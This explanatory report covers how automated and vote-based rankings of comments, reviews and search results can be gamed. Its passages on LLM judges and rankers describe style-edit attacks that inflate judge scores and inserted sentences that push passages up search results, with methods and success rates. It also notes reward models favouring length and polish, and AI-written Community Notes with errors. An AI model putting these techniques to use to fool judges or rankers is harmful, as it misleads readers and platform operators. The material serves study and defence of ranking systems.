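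Automated checks could miss errors in an AI note that raters like. X's tests for new AI accounts require at least 95% of their links to work, but don't check whether the linked pages support the notes. The Community Writer checks evidence only with a model that compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources, and only for posts with images or video. Collaborative Notes use a language model to estimate each draft's accuracy and reject low scores, but the system can retry up to ten times, so an error that the estimate catches only some of the time has several chances to get through.

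Independent developers can be stricter. *World's First AI Community Note*, by the blogger nathanpmyoung, describes a bot that opens the page it has cited and checks that the text supports the note, because language models often invent links. Many of the crowd-approved health notes would have failed this check. The bot used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether to write a note and to check it, so one misunderstanding could affect both steps.

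Human raters do catch some mistakes. Columbia Journalism Review found errors in AI-written notes, including one that called Donald Trump a "private citizen", and reported that raters had kept these notes from appearing. It also described an AI account that wrongly disputed the date of a video of the "No Kings" protests and later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistaken note. The most direct test would be to repeat the vaccine study on AI notes, with experts checking a random sample of those X has shown.

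## How far do automated scorers reward style over substance?

Automated scorers learn from human judgements, so they can pick up people's tendency to mistake good wording for good content. They can also exaggerate it. In the Reddit experiment by Shahid and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured conciliatory replies more often than people did.

### How a scorer learns style

Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled comments, and chatbots go through a similar stage. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a "reward model" to predict the choice. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

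P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit people's choices, but the formula doesn't include why people preferred A. In the Reddit experiment, a scorer that detected only the conciliatory style would have matched 68% of the workers' choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and a site may later use the same chatbot to judge comments.

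More data does not necessarily stop scorers from rewarding style over substance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules fit the same preferences, however large the sample. Training therefore can't always separate a trait that makes answers good from one that merely accompanies good answers. Length is the best-known case. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites research in which reward models often favoured longer answers even when they were no more helpful. Because long answers often do contain more information, a scorer that relies on length will still do well on ordinary tests.

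Removing a scorer's preference for one style can strengthen its preference for another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the length penalty affected neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

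Researchers measure style bias by changing how an answer looks while keeping what it says. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a judge unbiased if the average score stays the same after any change that preserves the facts and the logical structure. For example, "Most shops gained, but nine lost money" should get the same score whether it is written as a sentence or as a two-item list.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this kind of test on five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared a formatted answer with a plain version of the same text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the formatted version always wins. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so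 Soumik also ran a small check in which two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

The results for length were more mixed. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding content. Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose the padded version (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. When the shorter answer was cut off instead, all five models chose the complete one in 88–100% of cases, so they responded to substance when the difference was obvious.

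Tone can also raise or lower a score. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five LLM judges and found that most marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even though this did not affect whether the answers were correct. A judge with this bias would rank a careful comment below an overconfident one. But GPT-4 favoured conciliatory replies when asked which reply was more constructive. The effect of a measured tone probably depends on the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt.

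### What repeated tries add

A scorer's style bias distorts the ranking even if no writer knows about it. Writers can exploit the bias when they can submit several versions of a text, see the scores and keep the version that scores highest.

Suppose a writer has a language model produce 25 versions of the same comment with identical content, so the scores differ only because of wording and chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 3 versions will on average score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 25 almost 2. If the standard deviation is half a point, choosing the best of 25 adds about one point. Some of that gain is luck, because a judge may give the same text different scores on different occasions. The lucky part tends to disappear when the judge scores the text again, while any gain from the judge's bias toward certain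 wording will last. The writer can gain more by noticing which changes raised the score and building on them.

*Review Arcade* (2026) tested how revision affects the scores AI reviewers give scientific papers. A language model revised each paper through ten rounds of review and editing, with instructions not to make any profound change to the content, and the scores rose by a statistically significant amount. They rose by a similar amount without that restriction. The study leaves open whether this was gaming, since the edits may have improved the papers.

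### Style edits against LLM judges

Yang, Hooi and colleagues presented the most direct test, *Turning Bias into Bugs*, at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Their attacker sees only the judge's verdicts and gets 25 interactions per question. In each round, a program takes one of the three best versions so far, has a small language model apply one of eight kinds of edit, and records the change in score. The program chooses edits with a method from research on news recommendation, mostly repeating the kinds that have worked on similar answers and occasionally trying one it has rarely used.

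The researchers attacked five judges on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, two sets of user questions for comparing chatbots, and on a third task, reviewing machine learning papers written by AI systems. Overall, the edited text scored higher than the original in more than 65% of cases, and the typical gain was 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale.

| Judge | Average gain on the chatbot benchmarks | Paper review score, before and after |
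|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2.01 | 6.01 → 6.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.91 | 5.67 → 7.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.73 | 5.28 → 7.44 |
| o3-mini | 1.36 | 7.43 → 7.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.35 | 7.90 → 8.38 |

The 65% figure comes from the harder setting, in which the judge compared two answers. When the judge scored Arena-Hard answers one at a time, about 95% of attacks raised the score by at least a point. In the AlpacaEval comparisons, the original answers nearly always lost to GPT-4o's reference answers, with an average verdict of −0.83 on a scale from −1 (always loses) to +1 (always wins). After the edits, the average rose to 0.27.

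Scores rose less on the paper reviews. Two judges raised their scores by about two points and the other three by less than half a point. Llama and o3-mini had started high, so their scores had little room to rise. But Qwen, the easiest judge to sway on the chatbot questions, started at about 6 and barely rose. A judge that is easy to manipulate on one task may therefore be fairly steady on another.

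Yang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the attack. These are their results for the factual questions in AlpacaEval, with the judge scoring one answer at a time:

| Attack | Score rose by at least one point | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite for clarity | 64.1% | 1.38 |
| 25 rounds of rewriting for clarity | 78.3% | 1.86 |
| 25 rounds of randomly chosen style edits | 94.8% | 2.73 |
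| 25 rounds of edits chosen by the full method | 96.0% | 2.85 |

The learning method did little better than random choice in this setting. Most of the advantage came from trying many different edits, which anyone with a language model and a visible score could do. The first row is more worrying for a site that hides its scores, because a single rewrite needs no feedback and still gained almost half as much as the full attack. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a clearer answer is a better one. Luck also contributed to the gains in the other rows, but it can't explain the difference between the second row and the last, since both had 25 rounds.

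The researchers had GPT-5 check whether each kind of edit preserved the meaning. Most kinds scored 0.94 or more on a scale from −1 to 1, but two scored 0.89 and 0.72, and some edits add statements that were not in the original. The edits are therefore not purely stylistic, and part of the gain may come from changed content.

The researchers compared the score changes with 18 measurable features of the text and found that longer text went with higher scores from all five judges. The judges differed on other features, one of which went with higher scores from Gemini and Qwen but lower scores from o3-mini and DeepSeek. Most of the successful attacks failed when the researchers gave the same answers to a different judge. An attacker who doesn't know which model a site uses therefore loses much of the advantage, though padding might still help. Answers tuned to Qwen did comparatively well with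 other judges, but Qwen resisted answers tuned to them. The researchers suggest this is because developers train other models on Qwen's output, which passes on its preferences, but they did not test this.

### Text written for search rankers

Search engines have a much longer history of dealing with writers who tune their text. Early spammers repeated search terms, and search engines added filters to catch them. Modern search uses neural networks to estimate how well a passage answers a query, but these can be manipulated too. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that replacing a few important words with synonyms could move a document up the results. The attacker saw only the order of the results, used it to train an imitation of the ranker, and then used the imitation to find which words mattered.

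Chen, Liu and Liu (2024) later applied such methods to opinions in *Research on the Reliability and Fairness of Opinion Retrieval in Public Topics*, using news articles that supported or disputed a headline. A program identified each article's stance and put a short machine-written string in front of the articles on the chosen side. The most effective method raised the share of disputing articles in the top five results from about 30% to 76% when that side was chosen, and the share of supporting articles from about 44% to 80% when theirs was.

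Chen and colleagues then asked ten PhD students to rate how credible two topics were on a scale from 1 to 9. Five students read the original results and five read the manipulated ones. Their average ratings were 5.8 and 6.4 respectively for the first topic, and 4.8 and 8.2 for the second. With five people in each group, this is only suggestive. The attack also assumed full knowledge of the ranker's internals, which an ordinary writer would not have. But this experiment is the closest of these to a comment section, because it changed which side of an argument people read first.

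The strongest recent work needs much less access. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write one sentence that raises a passage's position in the results. To build their system, CRAFT, they had a language model propose sentences, fine-tuned a model on those that worked, then trained it further to favour sentences that put the passage in the top ten over those that narrowly missed. The inserted sentence had to read naturally and could not answer the query itself, and the rest of the passage stayed unchanged.

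The researchers tested CRAFT on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, and on the 2019 and 2020 query sets of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They targeted passages ranked 51 to 100 and passages at the bottom of a list of a thousand. The table gives the share that reached the top ten on the ranker that CRAFT trained against and on RankZephyr, a ranker built on a language model with seven billion parameters.

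| Test set and starting position | Ranker used in training | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 51–100 | 44.5% | 19.0% |
| MS MARCO, 996–1,000 | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| TREC 2019, 51–100 | 79.5% | 41.1% |
| TREC 2019, 996–1,000 | 56.9% | 23.5% |
| TREC 2020, 51–100 | 79.7% | 41.9% |
| TREC 2020, 996–1,000 | 53.8% | 23.5% |

For comparison, the word-swapping attack from 2022 moved only 1.2% of the mid-ranked MS MARCO passages into the top ten. On the same collection, CRAFT moved the bottom passages up by about 940 places on average. In one example, adding a sentence moved a passage about employee expenses from 72nd to 4th for a query about filling out a tax return. The altered passages scored almost the same as the originals on automatic measures of fluency and grammar. The MS MARCO results are probably lower than the others because the researchers had earlier failed to produce strong examples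 for 125 of the 200 test queries.

CRAFT's text worked on rankers it was not trained on, whereas Yang and colleagues' edits mostly failed on new judges. This is probably because search rankers all estimate relevance to a query, so text that fits the query helps with any of them, while a preference for some kind of formatting may be specific to one model. RankZephyr was harder to fool than the other rankers, but it is far smaller than the models a large platform could use, so this result is weak evidence about how easily those could be fooled.

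### Does this carry over to comments?

No one seems to have published an attack of this kind on a system that ranks readers' comments, or a repeat of the ICML study on models released in 2026. The evidence for comment ranking is therefore indirect, and each part of it has a gap.

The largest difference between the experiments and a real comment section is access to scores. A commenter can see where a comment lands, but votes, replies and new comments also move it, so position is a noisy substitute for a score. Each try is also a public post that moderators may notice. Product search is closer to the experiments. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a seller who can rewrite only one listing but may query the language model that ranks them all. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that crafted but natural-sounding text could push products up the rankings of several open-source models. Like the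 seller, a commenter can rewrite only their own text, but they can't query the ranking model.

Some writers can get scores anyway. If a site buys its scorer from a public service, anyone else can pay to query the same service, or query it for free, as they could with Perspective API. Platforms can also search for high-scoring text themselves. X's Community Writer does this when it picks among its own drafts by classifier score, although a handful of drafts leaves much less room for exploitation than 25 rounds.

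A judge model's age matters less than one might expect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) put five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two older ones through twelve tests of whether an irrelevant cue changes the verdict. Because almost any cue has some detectable effect, the paper counts a bias only when the effect exceeds a set margin.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Median 2026 judge |
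|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance | 14.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Tests showing a bias, margin of 2 in 100 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Tests showing a bias, margin of 10 in 100 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The new judges were about as easily swayed as GPT-4o, but many of the cues that sway them count against the text that carries them, which doesn't help an attacker. The paper reports how ten cues changed the share of verdicts in favour of the text carrying them. With the median 2026 judge, the most helpful cue raised that share by 7 percentage points and the most harmful lowered it by 68. A single trick therefore gains little on these models. An attacker who can test many edits and discard the harmful ones might gain more, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

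Wording can also sway toxicity filters. The 2022 paper on word swaps cites research in which tiny changes to a character or a word fooled older text classifiers. Language models respond to wording in subtler ways. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared toxicity labels from Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models with reference labels on real comment threads. The models' labels made deeper replies look more toxic, relative to earlier ones, than the reference labels did. When comments that addressed someone as "you" were rewritten in the third person, this distortion fell by 67% for Haiku and 73% for Sonnet.

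The same edit had much less effect on comments that really were toxic. Haiku flagged 65.0% of them before the rewriting and 60.7% after, and Sonnet flagged 74.6% before and 71.0% after. Avoiding "you" would therefore help few abusive comments get past such a filter. The bias mainly harms people who speak to each other directly and politely, because the filter is more likely to demote their comments.

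Most other research on hostile comments studies attacks on systems other than comment rankers. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on programs that judge a news story partly by the comments beneath it. Attackers can change the verdict by adding machine-written comments or selecting genuine ones. This shows that comments can mislead a program, but not that the misleading comments would themselves rank highly.

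The experiments also leave the central question about superficially balanced comments mostly unanswered, because they rarely compare a polished false text with a plain true one. Yang and colleagues started from good answers and tried to keep the content fixed, while CRAFT's rankers estimated relevance, not truth. Yang and colleagues do cite research in which judges preferred well-written but incorrect answers to rougher accurate ones. Comment rankers may have more trouble, because the facts are often local and missing from the model's training. A judge given only the resident's rewritten comment about Mill Street cannot detect that it omits the fact that most shops earned more. If the operator also supplies the council's survey, the judge can check for the omission, and its bias toward polish matters less.

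## Which attack patterns are known from news comments, product reviews and recommender systems?

An attacker can reword a comment alone, but also needs accounts to manipulate a ranking that depends on votes or ratings. Vote and rating fraud is much older than LLM judges, and courts, police and researchers have documented it in detail. Many of the best records come from South Korea, where 63% of adults get their news mainly from one website, the portal Naver, according to *Cross-National Information Attacks* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

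### Vote rigging on Naver

Naver carries articles from the major news outlets and lets readers comment on them and vote on each other's comments. In 2012 readers could sort comments by date or by likes minus dislikes. Kim and colleagues describe a later ranking by the share of likes among all votes. Ranking by share means it takes fewer dislikes to bury a comment. Suppose a comment has 90 likes and 10 dislikes, and 20 hostile accounts each add a dislike. Its net score falls from 80 to 60, which still beats a rival with 8 likes and 1 dislike. But its share of likes falls from 90% to 75%, below the rival's 89%.

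Comment rigging was already widespread before the presidential election of December 2012. Lee (2018), in *Characterization and Detection of Political Manipulation in Online Communities*, collected 377,634 comments by 121,279 users of Naver and a smaller portal, Nate, from the six months before the election, and recorded the votes on each comment every five minutes. One comment, which accused a candidate of giving North Korea money that paid for nuclear weapons, went from no likes at 21:20 to 122 at 21:25, then gained only 29 more over the next five and a half hours. Manipulators tended to post as soon as a discussion opened and then vote for their own comments from many accounts, because each account could vote only once per comment. Opponents sometimes responded with a burst of dislikes.

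After prosecutors began investigating claims that government agencies took part in the rigging, about 18% of the comments disappeared, compared with a normal rate of 1–3%. Lee used these deletions to help identify manipulators. Five experienced forum readers reviewed the evidence and labelled 2,639 users, or 2.2%, as manipulators. Lee's detection program, which used clues such as voting speed, shared timing and political vocabulary, found more than 90% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the other 118,640 users. That could still be almost 600 people, so up to a fifth of the flagged accounts could be innocent. One of the largest groups the program found was a set of 80 accounts that had worked together on more than a thousand comments.

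In the most famous case, which began in late 2016, Kim Dong-won, a blogger known as Druking, and his associates used a program called King Crab to click automatically on news comments. The indictment described more than 88.4 million click signals, or about 74 per comment, on 1,188,000 comments under about 76,000 articles on Naver, Daum and Nate, according to Baek's *A Fateful Week of 'Comment Manipulation'*.

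Kang reports in *South Korean police uncover online comment manipulation from influential online blogger* that, according to police, the group used 2,290 accounts over two days in January 2018 to make about 2.1 million clicks on some 20,000 comments under 675 articles. On average, that is about 105 clicks per comment and more than 900 per account. Because the program added likes, the group could promote other people's comments without having to write persuasive ones itself.

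The Supreme Court confirmed a three-year sentence for Druking in early 2020, on charges that included comment manipulation and bribery, as Kim reported in *'Comment Manipulation' by Druking Kim Dong-won Sentenced to 3 Years*. In July 2021 it also confirmed a two-year sentence for Kim Kyung-soo, the governor of South Gyeongsang Province. He was an ally of President Moon Jae-in, whose election campaign the rigging was meant to help. According to Oh and Cho's *'Moon Bokshim' Kim Kyung-soo sentenced to 2 years in prison confirmed*, the main dispute was whether the governor had watched a demonstration of King Crab at Druking's office. He denied it, but the courts found it proven. According to Daum News' *Ruling camp should apologize*, the judges also accepted the figure of 88.4 million signals.

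The governor was convicted of obstructing business by computer, an offence against the portals whose rankings the group had distorted, so the judges did not need to decide whether the clicks had changed anyone's vote. They acquitted the governor of a separate election-law charge over the offer of a diplomatic post to Druking, because that offence requires a specific election and a specific candidate.

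### How Naver changed its rankings

Naver first tried to slow the clicking. From April 2018, one account could post up to three comments per article and click like or dislike up to 50 times a day, with ten seconds between clicks, according to *Naver Strengthens Comment Policy Ahead of Presidential Election*, by Kang. Under that limit, the 2,290 accounts from January could have made 229,000 clicks in two days, about a ninth as many as they made.

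Attackers could get around the limit by adding accounts, which were cheap. HanCinema's *Korean Portals Drag Heels Over Online Opinion-Rigging* put the price of a one-day account at 900 won, then about 83 US cents. At 50 clicks per account per day, 2.1 million clicks would have cost about 38 million won, or $35,000. A hundred likes on one comment would have cost about $83. The limit also did little to stop "coordinate sharing", in which members of a group pass around a link and vote by hand.

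In May 2018, Naver decided to let each publisher choose whether to allow comments and how to sort them, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. In 2021, Naver began counting deleted comments toward its three-comment limit, which closed a loophole. From April 2025, Naver alerted publishers when reactions to a comment surged so that they could change the sort order, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Implement Measures Against News Comment Manipulation from April 29*. The system had detected about sixty surges by October.

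By then Naver had started to abandon ranking by votes. Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"* reports that in September 2025 it limited sorting to newest first, as part of an overhaul centred on politics. It also planned to hide comments on political articles by default and to close the list if likes or dislikes surged abnormally. Before the June 2026 local elections it removed comments from the foot of political and election articles (Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Block Comments at the Bottom of Politics and Election Sections*, 2026). Since April 2026 it has also closed the comments on any article where its AI filter finds too many malicious ones (Asia Business Daily, *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments*, 2026).

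Sorting by newest leaves no vote score to rig, but it favours whoever posted last, and readers lose whatever help the votes gave them in finding good comments. Naver accepted these drawbacks after seven years of trying to make its votes harder to manipulate.

### Finding rigged threads from vote counts

Court cases cover only the groups that were caught. *Identifying and Quantifying Coordinated Manipulation of Upvotes and Downvotes in Naver News* (Jeong, Kang and Moon, 2020) attempts to estimate the scale of manipulation from six years of comments on the portal. To control the top of a thread, a coordinated group has to push down the comments already there as well as push up the ones it has chosen. The study identified a pattern that this left in the votes on targeted threads, then built a classifier with adjustable settings to find the same pattern elsewhere.

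The classifier uses only the number of upvotes and downvotes on each comment, so outsiders without access to accounts or voting times can apply it to any site that shows both numbers and sorts by the difference. Manual searches of partisan forums had identified only a few hundred targeted articles. The classifier found more than ten thousand threads with a high likelihood of manipulation, and a significant increase in recent years.

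The figure of ten thousand is an estimate that depends on the researchers' settings. Outsiders have few confirmed cases to check it against, so it is hard to know how many flagged threads are false alarms. Vote totals also can't show whether the votes came from software, paid workers or ordinary readers who followed a link from a partisan forum. The method identifies only threads, so a platform that wanted to punish the culprits would still have to find their accounts.

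Organised campaigns have become harder to distinguish from the activity of ordinary users. *Fake consensus in online news comment section* (2021), a doctoral thesis, studied duplicate comments on the Korean portals and the accounts that posted them. It found that manipulation had become more participatory and less organised. A limit of 50 clicks a day hardly affects thousands of volunteers who each vote a few times.

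Some campaigns may not need to rig votes, because they can get honest readers to vote for their comments by writing what angers them. Kim and colleagues started with 70 accounts that a Korean security institute had identified as foreign trolls, and collected 112 million Naver comments from 2006 to 2025 by 4 million users who were connected to those accounts or had commented on the same articles. Their model flagged 23,998 accounts as suspected trolls. These accounts mostly posted moral condemnation, and their comments condemning Korea drew more engagement and were more likely to reach the top than comments praising a foreign country. Among the comments with the most engagement, the condemnation most often targeted politicians, on both the left and the right. The flagged accounts have not been proven to be foreign agents, so this evidence depends on the model's predictions being broadly right.

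### Early votes and borrowed reputation

Attackers on smaller forums may need only a few accounts. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), the easiest and most common kind of vote manipulation is "vote nudging", in which someone asks a few friends to upvote a new comment. A writer can also downvote the comments ranked just above their own. The paper describes "brigading", in which a large group conspires to vote the same way, as fairly easy to detect.

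Nudging works because early votes affect later ones. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) tested this by giving new Reddit posts an upvote or downvote at random. An upvote raised the average final score and made very high scores more likely. A downvote lowered the average but did not make very high scores less likely. The paper estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they see, so a few friends can cast a large share of a post's early votes. The experiment tested posts, not comments, but both gather votes in a similar way.

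Attackers can also build a reputation dishonestly and use it later. On Slashdot, a technology news forum, selected users score comments from −1 to 5. Good scores raise the author's "karma", which gives their later comments a higher starting score. In *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, Oostendorp and Sami looked for users who gained karma by reposting old, highly rated comments as their own. They searched 20.8 million comments for repeated text and excluded likely quotations, anonymous copies and frequently repeated slogans. This left 735 probable cases by 423 users.

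The copies scored 2.15 on average, compared with 1.16 for all comments, and 30.4% of them scored 4 or 5, compared with 6.2% of all comments. They also scored 0.73 points higher than the copiers' usual comments. Most copies (78%) started a new discussion, compared with 30% of all comments, because an old comment rarely fits as a reply to someone else.

A system that looks for suspicious ratings would miss this attack, because the raters are honest and don't recognise the text. Their votes still misled other readers. The copiers' other comments had an average score of 1.38, compared with 1.70 for those of the people they copied, so the reputation system gave extra prominence to weaker contributors. However, most of the copies scored lower than the originals, which had all scored 4 or 5. The search could find only near-verbatim copies, so it would miss an old comment reworded by a language model,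 which can now do this in seconds.

### Shilling attacks on recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much a user will like an item from the ratings of similar users. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake users, often called shills or Sybil accounts, to change those predictions. Oostendorp and Sami credit Lam and Riedl, and O'Mahony and colleagues, with first pointing out the danger. A "push" attack tries to raise the target item and a "nuke" attack tries to lower it. The fake user gives the target the highest or lowest rating and then rates other items so as to look like a real person with certain tastes. The classic attacks differ in how they choose those other ratings:

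| Profile | Ratings of other items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings around the average for the whole site | The site's average rating |
| Average | Ratings close to each item's own average | The average of every item used |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few very popular items, random ratings for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top ratings for items that one audience loves, low ratings for others | What that audience likes |

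A small example shows why the other ratings matter. Ana has rated films A, B and C, and the system has to predict her rating of film D. It measures similarity by the correlation between two people's ratings of the films they have both seen, and then takes a weighted average:

predicted rating = sum of (similarity × rating of D) ÷ sum of similarities

Three real users have the same pattern of tastes as Ana. Across the whole site, films A, B and C have average ratings of 4, 3 and 2.

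| User | A | B | C | D | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | – |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random fake | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Average fake | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Before the attack, the predicted rating is (2 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2. Two copies of the random fake do not change it, because their similarity to Ana is 0, so their ratings have no weight. Two copies of the average fake raise the prediction to (2 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3.2. If the same two fakes rated film D at 1 instead, the prediction would fall to 1.6.

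A fake profile with random ratings could still influence someone whose tastes happened to match it, but an attacker who knows each film's average rating can reach far more people. A bandwagon attack, which gives popular films high ratings, gets part of this benefit more easily, because anyone can find out which films are popular and many real users will have rated them highly. A segment attack targets only a particular group, such as horror fans, who are the most likely to watch a new horror film anyway.

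Early experiments generally used small research collections such as MovieLens, a set of film ratings from about a thousand people, and added fake profiles equal to 1% to 15% of the real users, or roughly 10 to 150 profiles. A few per cent was often enough to produce a noticeable shift. The same percentage on a site with a million users would mean tens of thousands of accounts, far more than Druking used in January 2018. But the number of fakes needed depends more on how many real ratings the item has than on how many users the site has. If 30 similar users had given film D an average of 2, the two fakes would have raised Ana's predicted rating only to about 2.2. An obscure item with a few ratings can be attacked with few accounts even on a very large site.

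### Fake reviews and their votes

Some businesses pay for fake reviews, which include text as well as a rating. Seoul Shinmun's *‘가짜 후기’로 병원·음식점 검색 순위 조작…19억 챙긴 ‘불법 바이럴’ 적발* (2026) describes a group that police in Busan, South Korea, uncovered in July 2026. The group used stolen accounts to post 28,886 fake reviews for 707 hospitals, restaurants, hotels and other businesses, which raised those businesses in search results. It earned 1.9 billion won, or about 2.7 million won per business, for an average of 41 reviews each. Police sent the main operator to prosecutors in custody and referred 23 others, including advertisers, without detaining them.

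In 2017, researchers at the University of Chicago trained a neural network to write restaurant reviews that readers rated as useful and had trouble telling from real ones. Current language models write much better, so the main expense for a seller of fake reviews is now accounts that look genuine.

Many review sites also let readers mark reviews as helpful and show the most helpful ones first. Sellers can buy or trade these votes to promote a favourable review or push a critical one out of sight, without posting any reviews themselves. A recent case involved film reviews on Naver, which readers can like or dislike. According to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *[2026 국감] 최민희 "댓글 없애면 안 되나"⋯네이버 "긍정 기능도, 우려 공감"*, Naver found that errors after a redesign had let some reviews appear twice and some likes count twice. It also found abnormal traffic on several films, confirmed automated abuse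 on the reviews of *암살자(들)* ("Assassin(s)"), and asked the police to investigate. It temporarily showed that film's newest reviews first by default, as it had chosen to do for political news.

### When two ratings are enough

A rating system can itself amplify a very small attack. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items of known quality, which honest users rated from one to five stars with some random error. Each item began with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. New users then arrived one at a time and chose what to rate, usually favouring items with a high displayed average. They set the strength of that preference to 1.5, 2.5 or 4.0 in different runs. In the usual form of such a model, each extra star would multiply an item's chance of being chosen by about 4.5, 12 or 55 respectively.

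A single attacker submitted two ratings, five stars for the worst item and one star for the best. When items had no earlier reviews, the worst item climbed many places in the final ranking and the best one clearly fell. The attack also made the displayed ratings less accurate overall. The effect was much smaller when each item had two honest reviews. With five or ten, the attack added almost no error and the worst item rose only modestly. Fujisaki and Yang also report that an attacker who rated many items dishonestly did less damage than one who targeted two, because the wider attack blurred the differences in popularity that the system would have amplified. They describe this comparison only in words and leave the figures to supplementary analyses.

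Some users in the model were contrarians, who preferred items with low averages. Making 10% of users contrarian produced most of the protection, and raising their share to 30% or 50% added little. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at bringing the best one back. Fujisaki and Yang suggest that they resist a false popularity signal more easily than they rediscover an item that has lost visibility. This is a little puzzling, because contrarians in the model look for items with low averages and should therefore find the one that the attacker has demoted. The difference is less well explained than the finding that a few early reviews offer a lot of protection.

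Fujisaki and Yang recommend giving popularity less weight until an item has enough honest reviews, and showing new items more evenly at first. The Wilson lower bound already does something like the first for comments with few votes.

### The law on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. The commission can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule also covers fake followers, views and likes when a buyer knows or should know they are fake and uses them to misrepresent influence for commercial gain. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

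In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025 and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Google and Amazon both promised the authority in 2025 to do more against fake reviews, after investigations that began under older law. European Union rules that have applied since May 2022 prohibit traders from posting or commissioning false consumer reviews, and from claiming that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check.

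These laws protect shoppers, so they would rarely apply to someone who buys likes for a political comment. South Korea's offence of obstructing business can cover such a case because it protects the site's operation, whatever the votes are about. But the final judgment against the governor came more than four years after the election.

### What carries over to comment ranking

Every system that counts people has a problem if one person can easily get many accounts. Naver allows only accounts that have passed an identity check to comment, but the Busan group shows that criminals can use other people's accounts. A site can make each account less useful by limiting its votes. It can also give untrusted raters less influence, though this has drawbacks.

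The compounding of early votes matters even more for comments than for products. A popular restaurant may have hundreds of reviews that dilute a fake one, but each new article starts with an empty comment section, the condition in which the simulated attack did most damage. Platforms also have less time to respond. In the 2012 data, more than 98% of votes came within a week, and the comment about North Korea got most of its likes in five minutes. If a platform removes fake votes a few days later, most readers have already seen the distorted order. The simulation probably understates the effect of early votes, because its users rated the items they chose honestly, while the Reddit experiment suggests that people's votes shift toward the votes already there.

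Camouflage from recommender attacks applies only partly to comment sections. In a personalised recommender, fake accounts must resemble the target audience or their ratings will have little weight, as happened with the random fake in Ana's case. In a comment section that shows everyone the same order and counts every vote equally, fakes need to look ordinary only to avoid detection. This is one reason why Druking's accounts could make more than 900 clicks each and still affect the rankings. Under bridging models, fakes again need to imitate particular kinds of user, because the weight of a rating depends on the rater's past ratings.

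Showing every reader the comments in the same order also changes the attacker's goal. Someone pushing a film wants to reach the people most likely to watch it, which makes a segment attack attractive. Someone pushing a comment usually wants one of the few places at the top, where every reader of the article will see it. They can get there by upvoting the comment or by downvoting those above it, so promotion and burial become parts of the same attack. The attacker has to succeed only once per article but must start again under the next one, which suits groups with automation or many volunteers better than a lone user with a carefully built profile.

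## How can a few accounts fake agreement between opposing camps?

One person or group can fake agreement in a bridging system by using raters that look unlike one another. Selvam and colleagues call such agreement synthetic consensus in *Gaming Consensus*, a joint paper from Stanford University and X's Community Notes team, presented at ICML in 2026. They found that fewer than ten added ratings could lift some weak notes over the display threshold, at least in the core rating model without X's other safeguards.

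### Viewpoints come from past ratings

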